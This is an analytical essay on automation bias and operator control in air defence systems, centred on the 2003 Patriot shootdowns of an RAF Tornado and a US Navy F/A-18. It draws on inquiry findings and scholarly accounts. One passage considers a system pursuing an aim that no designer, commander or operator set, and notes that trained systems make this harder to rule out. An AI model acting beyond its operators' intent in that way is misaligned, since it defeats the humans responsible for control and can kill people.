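# Automation bias in air defence, and whether autonomous systems can act beyond their operators' intent

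## How air defence systems decide to fire, and what automation bias is

Air defence systems find aircraft, missiles and drones and shoot them down, usually with guided missiles or fast-firing guns. Three American systems appear repeatedly in the public record of accidents. Patriot is a truck-mounted missile system that the US Army first fielded in 1984. Aegis, the combat system of US Navy cruisers and destroyers, connects a ship's radars to its missiles. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against incoming missiles. In some settings, each can select a target and fire on it without a new human order. Watts and Bode (2021), in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, listed 28 air defence systems, which at least sixty states have operated. They warned that much about these weapons is secret, including the rules of engagement, which state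 when a force may fire.

The main argument for automation is speed. Crotale, a French missile system, and Goalkeeper, a Dutch naval gun, both have reported reaction times of about six seconds (Watts and Bode). In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, a US Army psychologist drawing on more than 35 years' work on air defence, judged ballistic missile engagements too complex and too fast for a person to direct step by step.

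These weapons have also destroyed aircraft that nobody meant to attack. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen. Explaining such incidents requires knowing which steps the machine carried out and which the crew did.

### One aircraft, from first echo to launch

Patriot is a good system for illustrating a whole engagement because the U.S. Army has published manuals for it. The Army's general manual on air and missile defence (U.S. Army, 2020) divides the sequence into surveillance, detection, tracking and identification, threat evaluation and weapons assignment, engagement, and assessment. *Operations and Training Patriot* (U.S. Army, 1987) is much older but describes in more detail who does what at the console. The Army has upgraded the system several times since, so some details will be out of date, but Hawley described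 the same two firing modes thirty years later.

During an air battle, the only crewed station in a Patriot battery is a shelter on the back of a truck. The crew controls the radar and launchers remotely from some distance away. Two people in the shelter fight the battle from display consoles while a third handles communications. One of the two starts and monitors engagements, and the other is responsible for keeping the battery from shooting at friendly aircraft.

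Suppose an aircraft flies into the battery's sector. Software steers the radar beam and registers an echo. The crew has little part in this. Operators can narrow the search, but the Army advised them not to, because a narrower search can only delay detection or miss the aircraft.

Once the software has a stable series of echoes from an object, it keeps a track, which is a running record of the object's position, speed and height. The battery reports the track to its battalion, where a second computer checks whether other batteries are following the same aircraft and sends back any identity they have already given it. An operator can delete a track, though the radar will probably find the aircraft again and start a new one.

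The next step is classification and identification, which are easily confused. Classification is the system's judgement of what kind of object the track is, such as a jet or a cruise missile, while identification is the judgement of whose side it is on. Part of the evidence for identification comes from identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends the aircraft a coded radio signal and marks it as friendly if it replies correctly.

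A Patriot crew can identify tracks by hand, but the Army preferred the automatic setting. It reasoned that software labels tracks faster and more consistently than people do, which leaves the crew free to handle special cases and check the software's labels. In that setting, the software keeps a points total for each track and updates it every few seconds. An aircraft gains points for friendly behaviour, such as keeping to a safe passage corridor, and loses them for behaviour that counts as hostile under the criteria, such as entering a prohibited block of airspace. It can also lose points for jamming or appearing suddenly on the radar, if commanders have authorised those criteria. The software labels the track a friend if the total is high enough, a hostile if it is low enough, and an assumed friend or an unknown if it falls in between.

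The crew can choose among three sets of weights, for peacetime, heightened alert and war, but cannot change the values inside a set. An operator's label overrides the software's unless the track sends a valid IFF reply in Mode 4, a coded military mode. That reply makes the track a "true friend" at once, even when the crew is identifying by hand. Operators can remove the "true friend" label but cannot assign it themselves.

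The label "hostile" on a Patriot screen reflects a score based on where the aircraft is, how it is flying and what it transmits. An aircraft can be labelled hostile without anyone having seen it. A friendly pilot whose transponder has failed and who has drifted out of the corridor gets no points for the transponder code or the corridor, and may be losing other points without knowing it.

Whether the software may fire on a track automatically depends on both the track's label and the weapons control status, which higher headquarters sets for the battery's whole area or for particular blocks of airspace within it. Under "weapons free", the software may automatically engage hostile and unknown tracks. Under "weapons tight", it may engage only hostile tracks. Under "weapons hold", it may engage none, although an operator can still fire on a hostile track manually. Friendly tracks are never eligible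 for engagement. If nobody selects a status, the system defaults to weapons tight, so it may still engage hostile tracks automatically.

The software then ranks the eligible tracks by threat. The U.S. Army's 2020 definition of threat evaluation is working out what an object is heading for, and where and when it would strike. The most dangerous tracks go into a queue that appears on both consoles.

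In semi-automatic mode, the system recommends a target and fires only if a person approves. On Patriot, the operator does this by pressing a switch marked ENGAGE for each target. In automatic mode, the system fires on any target that meets preset conditions unless a person stops it. It starts at the top of the target queue and may move to the next target if it cannot engage the first immediately.

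After that, the modes follow the same steps again. The launcher runs an automatic countdown and loads guidance data into the missile. In the 1987 design, the radar then steers the missile by radio command until just before intercept, when the missile begins to send back its own measurements of the target. Hawley notes that the crew can still abort in flight. In the 1987 design, one switch shuts down the radar and destroys any of the battery's missiles in the air, but it also erases every track, so a crew that used it to save one aircraft would lose track of everything else.

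The last step is to assess whether the missile hit and whether the battery needs to fire again. The chance to reconsider depends on the method of fire. In "shoot-look-shoot", a person or program evaluates the first shot before the battery fires a second. In "ripple" fire, the battery launches two or more missiles at set intervals, so the second may be in flight before anyone has evaluated the first.

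### When nobody presses anything

Hawley places control on a scale. In manual control, people perform most or all of the task. No Patriot mode is manual, since an operator who presses ENGAGE relies on software to track the target, guide the missile and usually label the target. In semi-automatic mode, a person is "in the loop", meaning the engagement cannot finish without one. Automatic mode is supervisory control, or "on the loop", in which the machine runs the process while a person watches and may intervene.

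Aegis offers much the same choices under different names. The first three columns below follow the comparison of the two systems' functions in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), and the last shows what happens if the operator does nothing.

| Function | Aegis | Patriot | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification by hand | A sailor weighs a track's location, speed, IFF reply and emissions, then labels it friend, unknown or hostile | A soldier does the same | The track gets no friendly or hostile label |
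| Automatic identification | Three separate rule sets, which the crew can activate singly or together: one sends IFF queries within a set area, one labels tracks, one removes false tracks such as weather clutter | A single mode labels tracks | The software's label stands |
| Engagement with approval | "Auto SM": the system picks out threats and notifies the crew | Semi-automatic mode: the system picks out and ranks threats | The system holds fire |
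| Engagement without approval | "Auto-Special": the system fires on threats that meet set parameters, and a person can halt it | Automatic mode: the same | The system shoots |

The modes in the bottom two rows can share the same radar picture, labels and threat ranking, and differ only in what happens if the crew does nothing. If the crew is distracted, has lost track of the battle or is still arguing about a label, the system holds fire in semi-automatic mode, which may let a real missile through. In automatic mode it fires, which may kill a friendly pilot. Neither default is safe in general, and the sensible choice depends on whether enemy missiles or friendly aircraft are more likely to be in the sky.

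Kahn and colleagues took the table's Patriot column from the 1987 manual and its Aegis column from a 1991 training manual and a 2003 thesis, so the table is more reliable as a comparison of designs than as a description of today's software. It also lists identification and engagement together, although they are separate settings on Patriot. A battery can identify targets automatically and engage them semi-automatically, in which case the person approving the shot works from a label that the machine supplied. This looks like human control on paper, but how much control the person has depends on whether they check the label.

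The two systems also differ in how finely a crew can adjust them. Aegis has several rule sets that sailors can turn on one at a time. Hawley's main complaint about Patriot was that its automatic mode is close to all-or-nothing and gives operators few chances to influence an engagement already under way.

Practice has also varied over time and between services. According to Hawley, when the Army first fielded Patriot, it told units not to use automatic mode. The system was later upgraded to counter ballistic missiles, and crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002 automatic engagement was the default in official guidance. The Navy had similar functions available, but it trained its crews to prefer human judgement and assigned several qualified sailors to identify a track.

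A commander can also set the same default through orders instead of a switch. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) describes "management by exception", in which controllers step in only to prevent prohibited engagements. It also distinguishes positive control, in which controllers identify aircraft and direct fire as the battle unfolds, from procedural control, which relies on rules everyone has agreed on beforehand. It warns that procedural control must not worsen a bad situation by causing friendly fire. Both management by exception and automatic mode rely on standing permission, which is authority to fire given in advance through settings and rules rather than for a particular target.

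### Automation bias and its neighbours

Semi-automatic mode is safer for friendly aircraft only if the person who approves a shot would sometimes refuse. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability warrants, even when other evidence contradicts it. Kahn and colleagues divide the resulting errors into two kinds. An error of commission is acting on the system's wrong advice, for example by pressing ENGAGE on a friendly jet that the software has labelled hostile. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no alert, for example by overlooking a drone that never appeared in the queue.

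Which of these errors kills a friendly pilot depends on the mode. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if the crew acts, so the danger is an error of commission. In automatic mode, it fires unless someone stops it, and a crew that does nothing because nothing on the screen looks wrong is making something very like an error of omission. Switching modes therefore changes which form of the bias is dangerous but does not remove it.

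Under this definition, following wrong advice counts as automation bias only if the crew had contrary evidence or could have got it in time, or if the system had a record of failures that should have made them wary. Accounts of accidents often leave this condition out. If 99 of every 100 tracks that a system labels hostile are hostile, and the crew has ten seconds and no other evidence, a crew that fires every time will hit one wrong target per hundred shots without showing any bias. A claim that automation bias caused a shootdown therefore depends on what the crew could have known at the time, which investigators often cannot establish.

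The term "automation bias" came to air defence from aviation. Kahn and colleagues cite a 1998 paper by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka, Susan Heers and Mark Burdick, which has the term in its title and concerns decision making in "high-tech cockpits". Hawley had raised the underlying concern by 1992, when he reviewed the existing research on people and automation, applied it to air defence command and control, and urged Army developers to be careful with Patriot's automatic mode. He says that his warning had no effect, and that some twelve years later a technical specialist on the Army's inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns told him the 1992 paper had predicted all of it. This is Hawley's account of his own work, but the research he drew on was publicly available.

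Complacency and loss of vigilance are related problems that often go by the same name. Complacency is a belief that the system will be right, which grows over long stretches in which it is right and leads people to skip checks. Loss of vigilance is a failure of attention. Even a person who deeply distrusts a machine will find it hard to watch a quiet screen for hours, because sustained watching is tiring and people do it badly. After the 2003 shootdowns, the general in charge of Army air defence training asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He was asking about vigilance, and teaching crews to be sceptical would not have solved that problem. Hawley adds that operators who rarely fight the battle themselves gradually lose the feel for it, notice trouble late and take longer to resume control.

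Kahn and colleagues divide the causes of automation bias into those that arise in the user, in the technical design and in the organisation. Their example of an organisational cause is Patriot. The Army made automatic engagement the default and drilled its crews by rote, and the system had a high reputation after the 1991 Gulf War, so operators who trusted the screen were doing what the Army had taught them. Hawley goes further and argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to.

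People can also trust a machine too little. Hawley describes operators who supervise so closely during a mass missile attack that they hold the system back when it needs to act quickly. Kahn and colleagues count the USS *Vincennes*, the Aegis cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a case of too little trust, because the system's output was correct and the crew failed to take it in. In such a case, people have misread the machine, but it has not exceeded anyone's intent.

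### Whose intent, and how a shot can exceed it

At least three parties form intentions about a shot, each at a different time. Designers decide years ahead what the software will treat as hostile. Commanders decide hours or days ahead which weights, airspace blocks and control status apply. The operator takes seconds to decide whether to fire, or makes no decision at all. An unintended engagement is an attack on something the commander or operator did not mean to attack, and it can happen even when the software works as its designers intended.

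Patriot's automatic mode shows how much these intentions can differ. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that its firing logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Firing at once made sense there because almost nothing friendly flew that high and a nuclear war would already be under way. Those conditions don't apply to Patriot, which covers lower and far more crowded airspace, where mistaken labels are much more likely.

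A commander's intent can mean either the settings they entered or what they wanted those settings to achieve, and the two can differ. A commander who declares a block of airspace "weapons free" doesn't want to kill a friendly pilot who gets lost and enters it, but the setting permits it. Most arguments over whether a weapon "did what it was told" depend on which meaning of intent the speaker has in mind.

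A shot can go beyond what people intended in four ways, which call for different evidence and different remedies.

An operator may approve firing because the system has wrongly labelled a friendly jet as a threat and recommended an engagement. The operator intends to destroy a threat, but the threat does not exist. The usual example is the RAF Tornado shot down in March 2003, which Patriot had classified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar emissions and so threatens the battery itself. Automation bias is one possible explanation for the operator's agreement, alongside lack of time and lack of any other information. These cases can be identified by a human approval that followed a false label.

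A system with standing permission to fire may do so in circumstances that nobody foresaw. Somebody set the conditions for firing earlier, and no one approves the particular shot. Mode confusion, in which an operator is mistaken about which mode a system is in and therefore about what a command will do, often contributes. In April 2003 an officer ordered Patriot launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, while the batteries were in automatic mode. The launch that followed destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. The software was following its settings, so preventing a repetition requires examining both the settings and what the crew understood of them.

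Equipment may malfunction, meaning that a part or program fails to do what its designers specified. This differs from what Hawley calls brittleness, the inability of fixed rules to cope with unusual or ambiguous situations. A scoring scheme that labels a lost friendly pilot hostile may be working exactly to specification. Real incidents mix these categories. The launch against the F/A-18 began with radar interference that produced a false ballistic missile track, so faulty sensing and a standing permission both contributed, and removing either might have saved the pilot.

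Finally, a system may pursue an aim that nobody gave it. Many people picture this when they hear of a weapon acting beyond its orders, but establishing it takes much more evidence than establishing that a system chose a wrong target. The system would have to choose actions because they lead to a result that no designer, commander or operator had set, and it would probably try another route if someone blocked the first. The Patriot described in the 1987 manual could not do that. Its point values are fixed, people choose the weights and the airspace blocks, and it ranks the queue by rule. If such a system shoots down a friendly jet, the explanation lies in the advice, the permission or the equipment. This possibility is harder to rule out for systems that acquire their behaviour through training instead of written rules, because their designers cannot simply read off which aims the system will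 pursue.

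## How a Patriot crew shot down an RAF Tornado in March 2003

Most of the public evidence on the loss of the RAF Tornado, ZG710, comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a six-page summary of an RAF Board of Inquiry's findings. The Board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses, and it shared information with parallel US Army investigations. It took twelve months, against a target of fourteen weeks, and Parliament's Select Committee on Public Accounts reported in 2007 that the delay was partly due to trouble getting American technical data in a usable format. The US Army classified its own boards' reports, but some of their conclusions are public because Hawley (2007) quoted them in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's programme for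 matching equipment to the people who use it.

### The last minutes of the flight

ZG710 was the second of two Tornados returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main was the pilot and Flight Lieutenant David Williams the navigator, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* page. It was 2.48 am on 23 March in Kuwait and still 22 March in London, so accounts give both dates. On the way back into Kuwaiti airspace, the two men ran through their checks and noted that the IFF switches were in the right positions. Main then began his descent.

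A Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its radar picked up the Tornado, and the crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. The track now met every criterion for a hostile missile, and the crew fired. The Patriot missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed both men aboard instantly.

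It is unclear how long the crew had to think. The Board estimated about one minute, while Hawley gave less than ten seconds. They may have been timing different things, but neither explained the figure. The difference matters because a crew with a minute could at least radio a neighbouring battery, while a crew with ten seconds could do little except accept or reject what the display showed. The Board's figure is better supported because the Board had the recorder and the witnesses. Hawley mentioned his in passing, in a sentence about ballistic missiles, and the software had not classified the Tornado as one.

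According to the Board, the crew decided to engage and then launched the missile. That is how semi-automatic mode works, although the Board did not name the mode. In *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a student presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Bertuccelli (2004) guessed from open sources that the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 happened in automatic mode. For the Tornado, the British findings outweigh that guess.

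### Eight contributory factors

The Board listed eight contributory factors. Five of them concern the Patriot battery.

The first was the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Patriot recognises hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado starting its descent towards an airfield fitted them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

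The crew sent the track an IFF challenge, got no reply, and may well have taken this as confirmation of the symbol. But the software had already treated a missing reply as evidence for that symbol, so the crew's challenge was not an independent check. Neither a missile nor a jet with a dead transponder replies to an IFF challenge.

The rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire on an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, and the crew complied with them. The Board objected that the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft once the software had classified it as such a missile. This was a serious gap, because Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, noted that the batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles and to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles.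 The crew was therefore permitted to fire because of the misclassification, since shooting at anything labelled as an aircraft, even a hostile one, would have been outside the battery's job.

The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had completed its training, but it dealt with generic threats and gave little attention to Iraq's weapons or to recognising false alarms. The Board concluded that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado's flight path changed. Waiting would have required no special skill, only a doctrine that allowed it and a crew willing to wait while a missile seemed to be heading for its own radar.

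Two of the factors involved IFF, one in the battery and one in the aircraft. The battery's interrogator for Mode 4, the encrypted military mode, worked throughout, but the battery had no codes loaded for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all the Coalition aircraft used. The ground crew had confirmed that the aircraft's Mode 4 worked before engine start, and a British missile unit that regularly tested departing aircraft logged no fault. Yet the Board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any challenge during the mission. It ruled out external damage and the possibility that the navigator had switched the set off. The most likely explanation was a power supply failure that might not have shown in the cockpit.

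The Board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. The effect of the Mode 1 codes is less certain. The Board said only that their absence made the accident more likely, and the codes would have made no difference if the power failure disabled the whole transponder.

The other factors on the Coalition's side were in planning. ZG710 kept to the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem, but it might have flown a different route if the planners had accounted for the Patriot batteries' positions and their missiles' arcs of coverage. There were procedures for an aircraft whose IFF had failed, but a crew could use them only if it knew about the failure, and the Board found the instructions on flying without IFF misleading.

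US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent. Nobody faced charges or discipline. The Board agreed that the transponder mattered. But transponders can fail, so an air defence that relies on every friendly aircraft having a working one will eventually fire on a friendly aircraft.

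### What the Board meant by "autonomous"

The Board called the remaining factor "Autonomous Patriot battery operation", meaning that the battery was working cut off from the rest of the force, not that a machine fired by itself. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay to a nearby battery, which had the voice and data links.

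The crew therefore had no direct link to the battalion's computer, which passes on other batteries' identifications. The Board thought a wider picture would probably have helped the crew recognise ZG710 as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. It also suspected that the battery's isolation had made the Mode 1 codes harder to obtain.

Atherton, a journalist writing in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, repeats the Board's phrase and then discusses Patriot's ability to identify targets and sometimes fire on its own, which is a separate matter. He judges that automation and its speed were probably sufficient to cause the loss, though working safeguards might have prevented it. The Board's findings don't support the claim that they were sufficient. A single Mode 4 reply would have stopped the engagement, and a pause probably would have too.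 The software produced a false label only because the aircraft was silent, and the loss still depended on an isolated crew acting on that label.

### Why the crew believed the symbol

The Board described nothing inside the shelter that contradicted the display. The track was coming towards the battery, there was no reply to the identification query, and the crew had no wider air picture to check the symbol against. A crew in that position could doubt the symbol only if it had reason to doubt the system in general.

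Hawley writes that a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot's engagement logic misclassified tracks, but that later software upgrades did not fully fix the problem and the Army did not pass the results on to crews through training or tactics. Crews went on believing that the system would not mistake an aircraft for a missile. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre as saying that testers had already identified the risk that Patriot would mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles.

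Training did little to make up for this. Units taught air battle operations much as they taught packing up and setting out the equipment, as routines to master. The Army's board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills" and wrote of crews "trained to such a limited standard" that they should not have charge of so lethal a system. Because the Army assessed crews on the same drills, a crew could pass every evaluation and reasonably think itself ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts, both in the battery and at battalion headquarters.

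Hawley calls the result automation bias, though only one part of the definition used so far clearly applies. The crew certainly trusted the system more than its reliability warranted. But the definition also depends on what contrary evidence they had or could have got in time, and according to the public record there was very little. The evidence that the display could be wrong was in the Army's test files. Automation bias therefore describes the organisation that set the doctrine better than it describes the people who fired.

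The crew saw the symbol, the battery challenged the track, and the crew fired within the time they had, so the Board's account does not suggest inattention. A more alert crew with the same training would probably also have fired, perhaps sooner.

### Decisions made years earlier

The Army nevertheless started by looking at inattention. Major General Michael Vane, the air defence commander at Fort Bliss, complained of a "lack of vigilance" among Patriot operators and asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate. The resulting study, known as the Patriot Vigilance project, ran through the summer and autumn of 2004. Its staff read the boards' documents, interviewed people who knew the system, and watched crews train. Vane wanted the study to explain how his branch had reached the point where such incidents were almost inevitable, not to analyse the two shootdowns again (the Tornado and,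 eleven days later, a US Navy jet).

Hawley and his colleagues answered him with a causal model that starts at the design stage, with what they called "undisciplined automation". Designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators. Nobody worked out exactly what those remaining tasks were, whether people could do them, how to train operators for them, or how reliable the crew and machine would be together.

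Matters then got worse because nobody acted on the record of misclassification, and because of what an Army board called a "fascination with and blind faith in technology", which Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had strengthened. The culture, the drills and the inexperienced crews followed from these two problems. On this account, over-reliance on the display was predictable by the time the war began.

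According to Hawley's review, the Army knew that Patriot's track classification was unreliable and assumed that operators would compensate, but never tested whether they could. When tests did reveal human problems, officials usually treated them as isolated training issues to fix later, and mostly nobody fixed them. Hawley also criticises his own profession. MANPRINT specialists kept assessing controls and displays as if people still ran the system by hand, while successive upgrades were turning the operators into supervisors.

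The Board's list supports Hawley's explanation over the simpler view that the crew made a bad call. None of its eight factors is an error of judgement by the crew, and most were out of the crew's hands before the Tornado took off. Later tests with different soldiers also support Hawley. Around 2006 the Army tested upgraded software meant to correct many of the faults seen in the war, and Hawley reports that simulated friendly-fire incidents, and the conditions that lead to them, were still all too frequent. If the problem had been one particular crew, different soldiers should have done better.

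The model only partly explains the shootdown. The United States had up to 40 Patriot units in the war, with the same basic design and culture, and nearly all of them shot down no friendly aircraft. Decisions from the 1980s and 1990s explain why every battery carried the risk, but an explanation of why this battery fired on this aircraft has to include the missing communications equipment, the missing codes and the failed transponder. Hawley himself describes the model as a broad, conceptual explanation. He was also not neutral, since he had warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in 1992, and his study did not compare the crews that fired with crews that saw a false track and held fire.

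Ding also looks for earlier causes, but in procurement. Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, followed a "waterfall" process, in which developers fix the requirements first and operators comment only at the end, when changes are expensive. Ding argues that earlier and repeated contact with operators could have shown that crews needed targeting software they could adapt to the threats in a particular theatre. This is consistent with the Board's complaint about the criteria. However, he does not identify a case in which an operator asked for narrower anti-radiation missile criteria and the process hindered the change. Much of his Patriot evidence also comes from Hawley, so the two accounts are not independent.

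Hawley and Ding disagree about how foreseeable the accident was. In his 2017 paper Hawley called the Patriot shootdowns "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to arise when the parts of a complicated system interact in unexpected ways. Ding thinks the term fits the Tornado badly, because the testers had anticipated the mistake. On the evidence here Ding is right. The exact combination of faults that night was bad luck, but the dangerous one, the software's misclassification of a jet as a missile, was a known defect.

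Hawley's team thought the crews needed much more expertise. His article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) defines this as the ability to think critically about a developing situation by drawing on deep technical and tactical knowledge. Ding doubts that experience would have cut the risk much, since a crew with so little time and information has hardly any basis for overruling the machine. Both can be right about different crews. An expert would have had a reason to wait if they knew that the base at Ali Al Salem was receiving aircraft all night and that Patriot sometimes mistook descending jets for missiles, but not if the Army had kept that defect from them.

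People also misidentify targets without software. CNA (2018), a US research organisation, attributes about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification, including a case in which soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. Leaving the Tornado decision to unaided human judgement would not have made it safe, especially because the crew worked in a shelter with no view of the sky.

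### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

Looking at the war as a whole, the Defense Science Board rated Patriot a substantial success against its intended targets. Nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas Patriot was defending. The batteries engaged all nine, and none caused damage or deaths. But the friendly-fire incidents exposed three shortfalls.

The first problem was IFF. Mode 4 "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. The second was a lack of shared awareness. People assumed that Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's airborne radar planes were pooling their tracks, but the communication links and the means of matching one sensor's tracks to another's did not exist. The panel wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", so isolation was common, though the crew that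 fired on ZG710 was an extreme case. The third was that Patriot relied on largely automatic operation and crews trained to trust the software, which made sense against heavy missile attacks but did not suit the war in Iraq. In thirty days there, the batteries faced nine enemy missiles while Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile.

That ratio affects how likely a missile alarm is to be real, which crews could not easily have sensed. Let F be the number of friendly sorties, H the number of enemy missiles, and p the chance that the software labels a friendly sortie as a missile at some point in its flight. If the software also identifies every real missile, the share of missile alarms that are really friendly aircraft is Fp ÷ (Fp + H). The misclassification rates below are illustrative, since nobody has published the true one.

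| Friendly sorties misclassified | False alarms | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 4,556 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |

If the software mistakes 1 in 10,000 friendly flights for a missile, it handles 99.99% of them correctly, and almost any operator would call it trustworthy. Yet nearly a third of its missile alarms would be for friendly aircraft. At 1 in 1,000, or 99.9% correct, more than four in five would be. Someone who tells a crew that a system is reliable may mean that it rarely mislabels an aircraft or that its alarms are usually right. With so few enemies in the sky, a system that rarely mislabels aircraft can still raise alarms that are often wrong.

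By Hawley's count, American Patriot units made eleven engagements during the war, and two of them (18%) hit friendly aircraft. Ding gives 25% because he also counts an incident in which a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery after the battery's radar locked on to it. The battery did not fire in that incident, so 18% is the better figure here.

Two losses in 41,000 sorties is a shootdown rate of about 1 in 20,000. This leaves out any false alarms that a crew ignored or the software corrected in time, so the misclassification rate per sortie may have been higher. The rate per sighting was much lower. The Defense Science Board noted that with some 60 Patriot units in the field, there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft. If every unit saw every sortie once, there would be nearly 2.5 million sightings, and an error rate of one in a million would be enough to produce two or three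 false alarms.

A crew could still be right to fire. Bertuccelli noted that a ballistic missile that gets through might kill thousands, while a mistaken shot kills fewer than ten. Even if 82% of alarms came from friendly aircraft, firing every time would save lives overall as long as a missed missile killed more than about four and a half times as many people as a mistaken shot. The argument for shooting first is weaker with an anti-radiation missile, because it threatens the battery's radar and the people near it, so the losses from a missed missile and a mistaken shot are much closer in size.

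The pooled figures also overstate the reliability of the symbol this crew saw. All nine real targets were ballistic missiles. During the campaign, American batteries fired only once at something the software had labelled an anti-radiation missile, and it was ZG710. One case is not enough to establish a rate, but a misidentification is to be expected when software looks for every type of anti-radiation missile in the world and the enemy is firing few or none.

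## The Patriot launch that downed a US Navy F/A-18 in April 2003

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted someone to recheck a target before a Patriot battery fired on it. According to Hawley, instead of switching the batteries to semi-automatic mode, they left them in automatic mode and had them put their launchers on standby. The software could still select a target, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. About ten days after the Tornado was lost, an officer gave the order to return to ready, meaning only to prepare for an engagement. Two missiles launched and killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot.

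### From "ready" to launch

White was flying one of two F/A-18s back to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk* just after midnight on 2 April 2003. They were near Karbala, in central Iraq, where Patriot batteries were covering the Army's 3rd Infantry Division as it advanced towards Baghdad. The soldiers there expected missiles. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, reported that intelligence briefings had predicted heavy attacks with chemical warheads in the area. Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had travelled with one of the Patriot battalions but left before the shootdown, so his account of that night relies on unnamed sources.

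In Hawley's version, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. He attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. At the battalion's command post, the tactical director, who ran the air battle, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries prepared in case they had to engage. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the software already had a target that met its conditions, so the first launcher to become available fired.

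The missiles were PAC-3s, a new type that destroys its target by hitting it instead of exploding nearby. A PAC-3 has its own seeker, a small radar that guides it at the end of its flight. Hawley writes that the seeker found no ballistic missile where one should have been and picked up White's jet instead. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* gives the pilot's account as Navy officials relayed it to his father. White radioed that he had seen two launches and tried to evade the missiles, but they destroyed his plane in less than ten seconds. Riggs's sources said the display on the ground showed a destroyed ballistic missile, and the crews were euphoric.

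### What Central Command published

US Central Command, which ran the war, took more than twenty months to publish its findings and released only a summary. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted the command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that it and the unit it was defending were the target. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real, and the centre ordered a launch.

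"Ordered a launch" is the Post's paraphrase. NBC News quoted Central Command's summary, which said that the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", after which two missiles launched. That is much closer to Hawley's version, in which the order was about the state of the launchers and the launch followed from it. But Central Command also wrote that the staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which suggests they had already decided to fire, whereas in Hawley's version nobody had. If they had decided, they intended the launch and were wrong only about the target, like the crew that shot down the Tornado.

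Hawley's version is more convincing than Central Command's. He had read documents from the Army's boards of inquiry, and unlike Central Command, he explains how an order to prepare could produce a launch. Riggs's sources had described the same thing ten months before the summary came out, saying that an officer ordered the launchers up, which "cocked the gun" for an automated launch. Hawley's version is weakest on the director's state of mind, which he described fourteen years later without quoting any testimony from the director.

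The accounts also differ on what the radar had detected. Central Command and Riggs's sources said the crews mistook the jet for a missile, and in 2007 Hawley also wrote that Patriot had misclassified the F/A-18. Ten years later he described a false track that corresponded to no real object, and a jet that was in the wrong place. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and long-standing critic of Patriot, suggested a mechanism that could reconcile these accounts. Batteries close together might pick up each other's radar signals and generate false targets, which the software could match to real aircraft nearby.

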